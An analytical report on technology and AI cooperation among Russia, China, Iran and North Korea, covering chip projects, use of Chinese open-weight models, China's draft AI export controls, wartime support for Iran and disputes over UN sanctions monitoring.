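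Maggard told VOA that the partnership is limited mainly because neither side wants to share everything. In his report, he stresses that Beijing appears to have held back when cooperation did not serve its technological ambitions. He also judges that China needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. Trade figures support this view, as Russia accounted for only about 4% of China's foreign trade in 2024.

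### Element, Tramplin and Sberbank

Three projects bear directly on chips or AI. They have progressed to very different stages.

| Project | Announced | Contracted | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element: production in China | Chipset assembly, in its 2024 financial report | At least four subsidiaries in 2025; two acquisitions reported in April 2026 | Assembly has begun, by the company's account; no volume reported |
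| Tramplin: Irtysh processor based on a Loongson design | On the market | No terms with Loongson reported | No deliveries reported |
| Sberbank: GigaChat on Chinese chips | A hope, in May 2026 | No order reported | None reported |

Element, Russia's largest chipmaker, has been under US sanctions since 2022. It discussed assembly in China in its annual report for 2024, according to Gândul's *Rusia și China, cooperare accelerată în domeniul apărării*. In assembly, finished silicon is packaged for use after a factory has printed the circuits. This is a real part of chip production, but it does not require the lithography machines that China and Russia both find hard to obtain.

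Element's other steps suggest that it plans to stay. In April 2026 it reportedly bought designs for power electronics from a Chinese company, Shijiazhuang Tonhe Electronics. Ten days later one of its Chinese subsidiaries acquired a company that had sold it equipment. Element has also looked for Chinese-language teachers for its staff, Actualno reports.

Chinese equipment is also reaching Russia through Element. In September a Russian technology site reported that Kontrakt Holding, which Element controls, had delivered more than 100 pieces of chipmaking equipment within Russia and opened a Chinese subsidiary to handle logistics and quality control. Gândul describes the equipment as Chinese-made. These deliveries could matter more in the long run than assembly in China, because they may help Russia make more of its own chips. But the machine types and buyers are unknown, and 100 pieces could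 be anything from a few production lines to a collection of minor tools.

The Kyiv Independent says C4ADS expects the moves to help Element produce military-grade electronics, but World Journal's *調查報告：中俄軍工合作加速升級 美與盟友應強化管制* (2026) says C4ADS found too little evidence that Element already makes them in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Element has begun making chips in China for the Chinese car market, which would make it a supplier to China as well as a customer.

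None of this gives Russia AI chips. Element has reached joint production, or come close to it, in power electronics, which control the flow of current in cars, chargers and motors. Companies can make these parts in much older factories than AI processors require, but the parts would do little for a Russian data centre.

Tramplin Electronics was set up in 2025. Its Irtysh processor uses a design from Loongson, a Chinese company that makes general-purpose processors with its own instruction set, the basic commands a processor can execute. Programs written for Intel's processors must therefore be translated or adapted to run on it. A customer that has paid for this work has a reason to stay with Loongson even after sanctions end.

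Irtysh is a general-purpose processor, which can manage a server's work but is far too slow to train a large AI model. A Russian data centre could use it alongside AI chips, but not instead of them.

The case is still interesting because the design belongs to Loongson. Russian press reports in December 2022 claimed that Beijing had barred exports of Loongson processors, including to Russia, because the Chinese defence industry used them. If they were right, Beijing has since relaxed its position or treats a licensed design differently from a finished chip. Either would mean that Chinese willingness to share can increase. But how much it has increased depends on the terms of the deal, and it is not clear whether Tramplin received the design itself or only the right to sell Loongson's product under a Russian name.

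Sberbank's project is the most closely related to AI but the least complete. In May 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, told Russia's Channel One that he hoped to run GigaChat, the bank's main AI model, on Chinese-made processors. Huawei's Ascend 950 family is the most likely choice, according to Tom's Hardware. Sberbank had also bought 41.9% of Element in January. If the plan goes ahead, the bank would depend on China for AI chips while owning a large part of Russia's domestic chip industry. That would be consistent with wanting Chinese supplies but fearing reliance on them.

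### Russian use of Chinese models and joint research

Russian developers can benefit from Chinese AI without an agreement with Beijing. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can download them to run the model or train it further. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. The internet company Yandex also used Qwen's weights as the starting point for YandexGPT 5 Pro, which it released in 2025.

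This use of Qwen makes Russian companies more dependent on Chinese technology, but it is poor evidence of a bloc because American and European companies download the same files. Alibaba gives up nothing extra for its Russian users and cannot withdraw a model they have already copied. A Russian company also needs suitable processors to run the model, and these can be smuggled Nvidia cards. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Russia would lose access to new ones along with everyone else, unless it had a private arrangement.

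C4ADS counted 86 papers on drones and other unmanned systems that Russian and Chinese researchers wrote together between 2022 and 2026, or about 17 a year. It counted 36 between 2009 and 2021, or fewer than three a year. The papers include work by Evgeny Neretin, a department head at the Moscow Aviation Institute, and researchers connected with Chinese defence laboratories, which also funded the work. Earlier papers deal with algorithms for drones that fight autonomously, and more recent ones with keeping several drones in formation while they follow a target.

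The sixfold increase starts from a very low level, and drone research has boomed in many countries since the war in Ukraine began. A better test would compare Chinese papers written with Russians to those written with partners from unsanctioned countries. The count also covers only one field, in which the war gives Russia unusual experience, so it can't be used to estimate cooperation on large language models.

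Exclusion probably contributed to Russia's scientific ties with China. Maggard told VOA that Russian scientists have little money at home and that China is almost the only partner left to them. He doubted that they would seek such close ties with China if they could work with American or European institutes. Their choice looks more like convenience than a shared technological mission, but the ties may outlast the circumstances that created them. In June 2025 the Chinese government approved a joint institute between the Moscow Aviation Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has links to the Chinese military. Its students could work together for decades.

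### What limits China as a supplier

Demand for Huawei's AI chips far exceeds supply. Huawei plans to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors in 2026. The Chinese internet company ByteDance alone has committed $5.6 billion to them, equal to almost half of the $12 billion that Huawei expects from all its AI chips. Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders.

Sberbank might still get the processors it wants. An order of 10,000, a plausible number for running a large model for many customers, would take about 1.3% of Huawei's planned output. Beijing could arrange that for a favoured partner without much harm to Chinese companies. Huawei also designed the 950PR mainly to run models, which is what Gref said he wanted to do. Supplying the rest of Russia would also be possible, since the whole Russian market for AI processors was worth less than a twelfth of Huawei's expected revenue. The shortage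 gives Huawei a good reason to serve Russian customers last, but it does not fully explain why Sberbank has no reported order.

Fear of US penalties is another reason. Sberbank is under US sanctions, so a Chinese company that sells to it risks secondary sanctions. Huawei has already lost most of its American business, so the threat may deter it less than the bank that handles the payment. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments.

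The banks' caution has not stopped payments for ordinary trade. According to Chinese embassy figures in China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026), trade between the two countries passed $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 28.4% on a year earlier. Since the total is in dollars, higher energy prices may account for some of the increase. US officials would notice a large order of AI chips more easily than shipments of cars or laptops, so sanctions might deter it even while other trade grows.

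Western governments can also struggle to carry out their threats. In the spring of 2026 the European Union added the Chinese chipmaker Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic to its Russia sanctions. About a month later the European Commission proposed a nine-month exception because European carmakers had warned that they could run out of chips within weeks. Chinese suppliers that Western industry depends on may conclude that they can sell to Russia at little risk. Huawei's AI chips don't give it this protection, since few European companies need them.

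China also has little to gain in AI from helping Russia. Kaczmarski (2026) argues in *‘สี’กับ‘ปูติน’คุยลั่นที่ปักกิ่งเน้นย้ำระเบียบโลก‘รูปแบบใหม่’*, an Asia Times analysis that also appeared in Thai, that the Russian market is not rich or attractive enough for Chinese companies, even before they consider secondary sanctions. Russia also has few ways to help China obtain the chipmaking equipment and AI hardware that Washington withholds. The Soviet Union could pass steel and machinery to China in the 1950s because it had better access to them, but Russia today has worse access to AI hardware than China does.

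Russia can offer China military knowledge, including data on how Chinese equipment performs in combat. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026) adds discounted energy, and accuses Beijing of turning Russia's dependence into lasting advantages while avoiding the duties of an alliance. On this account, China has a reason to keep Russia supplied but not to make it technologically strong.

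Moscow is wary for its own reasons. CSIS's *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?* describes repeated Chinese theft of Russian technology as a major source of friction. Russia has prosecuted scientists it accuses of passing secrets to China, and Maggard reports that its security services worry about China recruiting military researchers. He believes Russia would lose its remaining bargaining power if it handed over everything it knows. He sees Splav's drone rocket as a warning. Russia had the technology for decades but found little use for it at home, and Norinco is now promoting similar systems to buyers in South-East Asia.

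Russia's government also wants to depend less on any foreign supplier. Maggard told VOA that some Russian companies boast of replacing imported parts for machine tools, but that their import records show they assemble the "Russian" product from Chinese components. These companies help meet the government's demand for self-reliance while making Russia more reliant on China. The government may be slower to limit this dependence because it is partly hidden.

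Analysts agree more about these limits than about what caused the partnership. Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026) calls it opportunistic and says that historical distrust and technological competition limit its depth. Defense Priorities' *Assessing the China-Russia quasi-alliance* (2026) also finds that cooperation is still mainly commercial. But it considers US foreign policy the main driver of what it calls a quasi-alliance, and warns that a more confrontational policy could push the two countries closer. That claim covers alliances and military pressure as well as sanctions, so it only partly supports the idea that exclusion from technology caused the partnership.

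Analysts' recommendations reflect the same disagreement. Henry Ziemer of CSIS told VOA that he expects cooperation to grow in 2027 unless the United States and Europe apply pressure, which he would aim at selected Chinese exports and research links. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities doubted that sanctions make much difference now, given how many Russia already faces and how China has responded. His point is strongest for measures aimed at Russia, since Chinese companies have more left to lose and pressure on them could still work.

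### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft is the best available evidence of how Beijing wants to share AI with foreigners. It would add the AI technologies, along with 17 others in biomedicine and solar power, to a catalogue China has maintained since 2001. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that Beijing would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

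According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's proposed export bans would cover software that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code, capable AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure, and models trained on China's "core data", the most closely guarded category in Chinese data law. A Russian ministry would apparently have no legal way to buy such an agent from China for its defence systems.

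Licences would apply to the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, use or safety.

Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture, and methods for training the model and running it faster. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 but none from DeepSeek.

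The parameter test suits China better than the test based on operations. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so many build large models that use only a small part of their network for each task. This reduces the number of operations in training but not the number of parameters. The top-ten test could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts and a model could qualify on one narrow measure.

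Separately, a company would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents important data and 2 trillion parameters as parts of one test, but both law firms treat them as separate. On their reading, a small model could need a licence because of its training data alone. JT&N also describes two exclusions. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other covers models in which important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training material, provided the model does not reproduce the data and the developer meets other safety conditions.

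The effect on a Russian user would depend on how it gets access to a restricted model.

| Form of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers) | Outside the model controls |
| Download of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Download of weights that a company publishes later | The company can use automatic licensing |
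| A copy on a Russian company's own servers | The exporter needs a licence |
| A copy on a Chinese company's own servers abroad | The exporter may qualify for an automatic licence |
| A lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the model controls |

Renting access through an API would be legally simple but politically risky for Russia. The provider could stop the service at any time, and a Russian bank or ministry would have to send its data to a foreign company. Under the draft, Beijing would regulate private copies on customers' own machines more closely than any other form of access, and these copies leave customers the most independent. Regulating access this way increases the supplier's power over its partners, as Hirschman would have predicted.

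Publishing weights would still be easy. China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences that would let companies export almost as soon as they report, according to its explanation reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). In July, the ministry had asked companies about a stricter idea, limiting foreign downloads of weights, according to UNN's *Китай рассматривает возможность усиления экспортного контроля за ИИ-моделями и чипами*, which relays the Financial Times. Companies warned that some of the proposals would slow their development, and their objections may have helped soften the draft.

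The draft would also require exporters to get a licence to transfer designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced methods, or with advanced packaging that combines several pieces of silicon. Products made with the listed technologies would not be controlled, according to Akin. Huawei could therefore sell Sberbank finished Ascend processors without a licence under this catalogue, but a deal that gave a Russian company an advanced AI chip design would need one. Tramplin's general-purpose processor might fall outside the rule because it is not an AI chip. The draft would therefore favour selling China's finished products over developing technology jointly with others.

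### Status of the draft and its meaning for Russia

The controls were not final as of early December 2026. The consultation ended on 15 November, as Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed two days later. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals. Fu, Baptista and Chen's *Les nouvelles restrictions chinoises à l'exportation protègent ses joyaux de l'IA* cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that Beijing was expected to adopt them by the end of the year and publish guidance later.

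One part took effect at once. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The duty also covers transfers already under way. Companies must state the recipient, destination country, expected value and intended use, as etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue. If companies comply, Beijing will soon have a better record of AI technology going to Russia than any outside investigator could assemble.

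The rules appear to target mainly Western companies. UNN's account of the July discussions mentions fears that these companies would acquire Chinese start-ups, as Meta tried to do with the AI agent company Manus before Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also mentions worries about cyberattacks. The ministry says the rules target no particular country.

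US controls give close allies easier access than other countries, but the Chinese draft creates no such category for Russia. The ministry singles out only the members of WAICO for extra support, for shared technology, training and common rules. If Beijing saw itself as the leader of a Russian-Chinese technology bloc, it might have exempted Russia. Beijing may still grant licences to Russian buyers more readily than to others, and the public would not necessarily know. Automatic licensing for joint research that uses foreign resources could also cover work with Russian institutes.

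In the Russian press, CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* ("China will restrict technology exports", 2026) said that Beijing wanted to keep control of key technologies while earning money from access to them. Four days after the announcement, Vedomosti published *Будет ли Китай делиться с Россией ИИ-технологиями* ("Will China share AI technology with Russia", 2026).

### The premiers' promise and earlier ones

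On 21 October, Premier Li Qiang and Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin met in St Petersburg and agreed to promote growth in AI, biotechnology and the digital economy. They signed a joint communiqué and agreed on cooperation documents in a wide range of areas. China Daily's account mentions no AI project, budget or quantity of chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry named energy, aerospace, finance and several other key areas of cooperation, but not AI. The committees listed as reporting to the premiers covered subjects including investment, energy, cultural exchanges and regional ties, but not AI.

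This promise is too recent to judge by its results, but earlier ones give some indication. In 2017 Russian and Chinese state companies set up a joint venture to build a long-range airliner, the CR929. By 2023 the Chinese partner, Comac, was developing the aircraft under its own name, the C929, and Russian officials spoke of their companies as possible suppliers. The partners had disagreed for years about how to divide the work and the market, and Western sanctions after 2022 helped to break up the partnership by making Russian participation riskier for a project that needed Western parts.

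Kaczmarski sees a similar pattern in diplomacy. Russia and China have condemned American dominance together since 1997, but they usually resist it in ways that take little work, such as vetoes at the UN Security Council, and avoid major joint efforts.

In their joint statement of May 2024, Xi and Putin promised regular consultations on AI and open-source technology. Around the start of 2025, Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with China, and the bank soon announced plans for joint research with Chinese scientists. About 16 months after the order, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said he was still hoping for Chinese processors to run GigaChat, the bank's AI model.

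## Iran and North Korea: technology ties and protection at the United Nations

Iran and North Korea exchange weapons and military know-how with Russia and China, but their documented ties in AI are much more limited. These consist mainly of surveillance equipment, analysed satellite images, exchange students and about 70 research papers. The United States has restricted trade with Iran and North Korea for decades, so they have little Western business left to lose. If exclusion alone drew states together, these two would have the closest technology ties of the four.

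### Chinese technology in Iran

Iran mainly gets ordinary electronic parts from China. *China-Iran Fact Sheet* (Ayres, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a primer for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), lists semiconductors, sensors and voltage converters among the Chinese components in Iranian drones. Many shipments pass through shell companies in Hong Kong. Iranian customs data showed about 1,300 Chinese shipments to Iran's defence ministry, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly receiving dual-use components, military intelligence from China*. Iran's own records are better evidence than accusations from its enemies, but the number of shipments is a poor measure of their size.

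Iran also obtains chips for drones and missiles by misleading intermediaries in places such as Canada, France and Hong Kong, according to ORF Middle East. Drones mostly use cheap chips that many companies sell. These chips would be of little use for training a large AI model.

Chipmaking tools would matter more, because they could let Iran make some chips itself. In March 2026 two unnamed US officials told Reuters that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been sending such tools to Iran's military for about a year. One official said the arrangement "almost certainly" included training (Holland and Alper, 2026, *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*). The officials did not name the machines, give quantities or say whether any of the tools were American, and they were speaking a month into a US war with Iran. SMIC did not immediately respond. SMIC is short of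 advanced tools itself, so it is unlikely to have given up any that could make AI processors. It also buys much of its equipment from other companies, so it may have sent Iran Western machines.

Satellite navigation is a clearer example of Chinese technology replacing an American system. In 2021 China gave Iran full military access to BeiDou, its alternative to GPS. Berliner Zeitung reports that Iran switched to BeiDou after Israel jammed GPS signals in June 2025, although it probably uses several systems at once. But in March 2026 Ayres and colleagues judged the public evidence too weak to settle how much Iran's forces relied on BeiDou. China gives up very little by sharing BeiDou, because an extra user does not reduce the signal available to others, whereas Huawei's AI chips are scarce.

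Chinese companies have also sold Iran surveillance technology. Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE had supplied Iran's largest telecoms company with a system for monitoring phone and internet traffic. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods. Tiandy sells facial-recognition software, so its business with Iran may include AI products. But Iranian engineers do not learn to build AI models by installing finished products.

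In 2018 the United States imposed a ban that nearly ruined ZTE after the company broke a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea, so other Chinese suppliers have good reason to be careful.

There seems to be no public record of a joint AI project between Iran and either China or Russia that has named partners and delivered equipment. USCC's *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline of China's dealings with Iran from February to August 2026, includes no AI chip sales or joint work on models. This is only weak evidence that no such project exists, because the timeline focuses on the war and could easily miss a civilian project.

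Chinese investment in Iran has also fallen short of what was pledged. In 2021 Beijing pledged up to $400 billion over 25 years under an agreement covering technology, trade and security. Ayres and colleagues report that little of the money has arrived, because Chinese companies fear sanctions. They mention one possible exception, a secret exchange of oil for infrastructure that may have been worth up to $8.4 billion in 2024. Exclusion made Iran more dependent on China but also made Chinese companies less willing to invest there.

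### Drones designed in Iran and improved in Russia

Iran and Russia's exchange of drone designs is the best-documented technology partnership among the excluded states. In 2022 Iran began shipping Shahed-136 attack drones to Russia across the Caspian Sea. Late that year the two governments agreed to make the drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Russia has built its own versions under an Iranian licence since 2023, and Berliner Zeitung cites an estimate that it was building about 2,700 a month in mid-2025.

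Russian engineers then improved the design's engine, navigation and resistance to jamming, Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po told the Financial Times (Judah, Foy and colleagues, *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says*). Russia also developed the jet-powered Geran-3 from another Iranian model, the Shahed-238. By March 2026, according to Western intelligence reports, Russia was sending drones back to Iran. Grajewski thought Iran might take them apart to improve its own drones.

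Long War Journal's *Russia continues to aid Iran in war with US, Ukraine says* (2026) reports that Western analysts believe Iran hit the CIA station in Riyadh with two of the improved drones. Many of the claims about deliveries to Iran come from Ukraine or unnamed Western officials, who have reasons to emphasise Russian involvement. The evidence for drone production in Tatarstan is much stronger.

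The partnership between Iran and Russia worked because Iran had a cheap weapon that was ready to use, and Russia had factories and daily experience of Ukrainian air defences. Both could buy most of the weapon's parts from traders. Neither country has anything comparable to offer in AI chips.

Russia began importing Iranian drones because the war in Ukraine created demand for them. Iran had by then been under a US trade embargo for 27 years, so exclusion does not explain the timing. Sanctions may still have made the deal easier by leaving Russia with less Western trade to lose.

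Sanctions also led Russia to build civilian technology at home. Berliner Zeitung reports that Siemens had a near-monopoly on efficient gas turbines for Russian power stations until it left in 2022. Iran had learned to make large turbines under earlier sanctions, but Russia has since put its own into series production. The fourth of its new 110-megawatt turbines was installed in July 2026.

### What China and Russia gave Iran in the 2026 war

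The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April did not last, and by September the war had reached a stalemate. Russia and China condemned the attack and are reported to have helped Iran, but they refused some of its requests.

| | Reported help | Refused or avoided | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Satellite images of US bases; a spy satellite; a probable shipment of rocket-fuel ingredients; an order for 300–400 shoulder-fired missile launchers | A defence commitment; open military aid | Denied supplying weapons to any side |
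| Russia | Satellite images and targeting data; drones and drone parts; an earlier order for 500 shoulder-fired launchers | S-400 air-defence systems; direct intervention | Kremlin dismissed "a lot of fakes" about the drones |

AI appears most clearly in the analysis of satellite images. USCC cites a Washington Post article on Chinese companies, including MizarVision, that used AI to analyse commercial satellite images and ship and flight data about US forces. In May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other companies, accusing them of publishing such images or supplying them to Iran. If the accusation was right, Iran benefited from Chinese AI without receiving the models or the chips that ran them. The supplier could also stop the service at any time.

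Leaked Iranian documents seen by the Financial Times suggest that the Revolutionary Guards also bought a complete satellite, already in orbit, along with access to ground stations run by a Beijing company. The Chinese embassy in London denied the report. Delivery of the launchers in the table is also uncertain. Reuters expected them to reach Iran within weeks of late July, but President Trump said Xi had promised him in May that neither China nor its companies would sell Iran weapons.

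Joja (2026), in *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran*, a Middle East Institute memo, says Russia's support also included parts for drones steered through fibre-optic cable, which are hard to jam. She says Russia kept delivering fighter jets too. But Russia refused to supply the S-400, the most advanced system Iran is known to have asked for. Western officials told the Financial Times that Iranians would need long training to use it, so Russian crews might have had to aim at American aircraft. Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contains no promise of mutual defence.

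China had larger trading partners than Iran to consider. Its trade in 2025 was about $108 billion with Saudi Arabia, about the same with the United Arab Emirates, and $41.2 billion with Iran, including oil that Chinese customs did not report. Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states during the war, and an Iranian strike badly damaged a Chinese company's building in Kuwait. According to The New York Times, China pushed Iran to accept the April ceasefire. The Washington Post reported a US intelligence assessment that China was also using the war to sell more arms to the Gulf states.

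Gulf governments can also offer Chinese technology companies much larger markets than Iran. If Huawei had AI chips to spare for the Middle East, it would have good commercial reasons to sell them in the Gulf first.

### North Korean AI research and Russia's payments

North Korea has been isolated for longer than Iran, but its known AI research output is very small. The most detailed count is in 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), based on a search of a database of scientific papers for about 800 technical terms. It found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th in the world. Chinese researchers were involved in roughly 70 of them, far more than researchers from any other country.

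The count is imprecise because some search terms cover general statistics, which would make it too high, and the database omits North Korean journals, which would make it too low. The topics ranged from textiles to cybersecurity. A 2017 paper used a neural network to control electric motors for industrial robots, and its authors included researchers from North Korea and China and one from an American university. 38 North found no sign that the joint work had direct military uses but warned that the knowledge could have them.

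In November 2016, UN Resolution 2321 prohibited most scientific cooperation with North Korea. The papers suggest that Chinese universities did not fully enforce a ban their government had voted for. But some of the work probably began before the ban. The motor study used grants that the same researchers had credited in a 2016 paper.

China was North Korea's main research partner in other fields too. Michigan Public's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) reports a broader analysis in which 913 of 1,304 papers had Chinese co-authors. China is a neighbour with large universities and would be a natural partner for North Korea even without sanctions, so these figures are weak evidence of what exclusion caused.

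North Korea has more trouble getting hardware than finding research partners. Hyuk Kim, the researcher behind the count, thought sanctions might have hindered its attempts to get AI hardware, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says*. He also saw a risk that North Korea could rent computing power through shell companies, though Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* notes that he did not accuse any provider of allowing this. The US rule of November 2026 might not catch a small user, but other sanctions already prohibit American companies from serving North Korea.

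North Koreans can also use publicly available foreign AI services. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to North Korean workers who were using ChatGPT to get remote jobs under false identities. The workers didn't need North Korea to have its own chips or belong to any bloc.

Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea, signed in June 2024, names AI as a field for joint research, but there is no public evidence that Russia has sent North Korea AI chips or built a model with it. Russia would have few chips to offer, since it relies on smuggled Nvidia cards itself. A year after the treaty was signed, Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia. But he also called UN sanctions a significant obstacle to cooperation, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration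 With Russia* (2025).

Russia has given North Korea mostly military equipment and fuel in return for arms and troops. The fullest public account is a May 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries allied with or friendly to the United States. The report found that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, millions of artillery shells and more than 11,000 soldiers. Russia had supplied air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment and more than a million barrels of oil products, far above the annual UN limit. It had also shared data on the missiles' performance in Ukraine, which helped North Korea make them more accurate.

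North Korea may also have helped Iran with missiles. Israel said Iran fired two at Diego Garcia in March 2026, about twice as far as Western analysts had thought Iran's missiles could reach. Iran denied firing them. Many suspect the missiles used North Korean technology, but no government has published proof, according to Berliner Zeitung.

### The end of the UN panel on North Korea

Russia and China once helped impose the UN sanctions they now obstruct. Both voted for sanctions on Iran in 2006, and for new ones on North Korea as late as December 2017. A panel of experts monitored the North Korean sanctions for 14 years. It collected evidence from governments, shipping records and its own enquiries, and published regular reports that named ships, companies and officials.

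On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the panel had come to serve Western interests and that the sanctions no longer suited conditions on the Korean peninsula. Russia wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year and set an end date for them.

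The panel was also investigating Russia. Its last report, about 600 pages long, documented several Russian breaches of the sanctions (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). This makes self-protection a likely motive, especially as Russia needed North Korean shells. But Russia and China had already proposed easing the sanctions in 2019, before the war.

The veto left the sanctions in place but ended the panel's reports, which other investigators also relied on. *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, used 12 years of these reports to map the networks that help North Korea evade sanctions. The Monitoring Team took over part of the panel's work in October 2024. Its members can share intelligence and publish what they find, but it has no UN mandate and no Russian or Chinese members.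 Russia can therefore dismiss its findings as Western accusations more easily than it could those of a panel that included a Russian expert.

### The dispute over restored sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted most UN sanctions on Iran but included a "snapback" mechanism to restore them. If any remaining party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Britain, France or the United States could veto continued relief and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

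Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September. These include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on trade in missile technology. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* summarises Russia's argument that neither the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, nor the Europeans, who had broken their own commitments, had the right to use snapback. Russia and China also say that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025.

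The first argument has some force, because American withdrawal did much to unravel the deal. The second depends on the first, because a valid snapback would have restored the old sanctions three weeks before the expiry date.

China also gives a political reason. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the US attacks on Iran the root of the crisis and said sanctions would make it worse, according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. American officials believe Russia and China want to hide their dealings with Iran.

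Russia and China's refusal had practical effects well before they cast a veto. Members of the committee that oversees the sanctions could not agree on a chair. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel that assists the committee, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The panel had still never had any members on 17 September, when the two countries vetoed a US proposal to extend its mandate for a year. Eleven states voted for the extension, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

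This was closer coordination than in 2024, when Russia cast its veto without China. It shows excluded states taking a common position, but doing so required little effort and no shared technology. China also keeps some distance from Iran at the UN. In March 2026 it abstained rather than veto a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on the Gulf states.

American penalties continue regardless of the dispute. In August the US Treasury widened its secondary sanctions to cover more dealings with Iran's technology sector and other sectors. China's imports of Iranian oil fell from about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025 to a provisional 534,000 in August 2026, which Reuters attributed to US pressure and wartime disruption to shipping. A Chinese company that sold AI chips to Iran would therefore still risk its Western business, even if the Chinese government considered the sale legal.

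France said after the September vote that it would study how to enforce the UN sanctions on Iran. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that one option is a monitoring team outside the UN, modelled on the one for North Korea. Countries on the team could inspect cargoes in their own ports, but they would have no right to demand records from Russia or China.

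## Which organisations and suppliers other countries choose

Russia and China needed only their own votes to protect Iran at the Security Council, but a technology bloc would need wider support, because China's three excluded partners are small customers. Most governments neither impose strict chip controls nor face them, so their choices will largely determine how big a Chinese-led market could become. Since December 2025 the United States and China have each invited these governments to join an AI organisation, and American and Chinese companies compete to supply their data centres.

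### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supplies, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The State Department said the initiative was not about isolating others, according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. But it also said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", which Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* takes as a reference to China. Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals during the 2025 tariff war, so fear of losing supplies also helped bring the coalition together.

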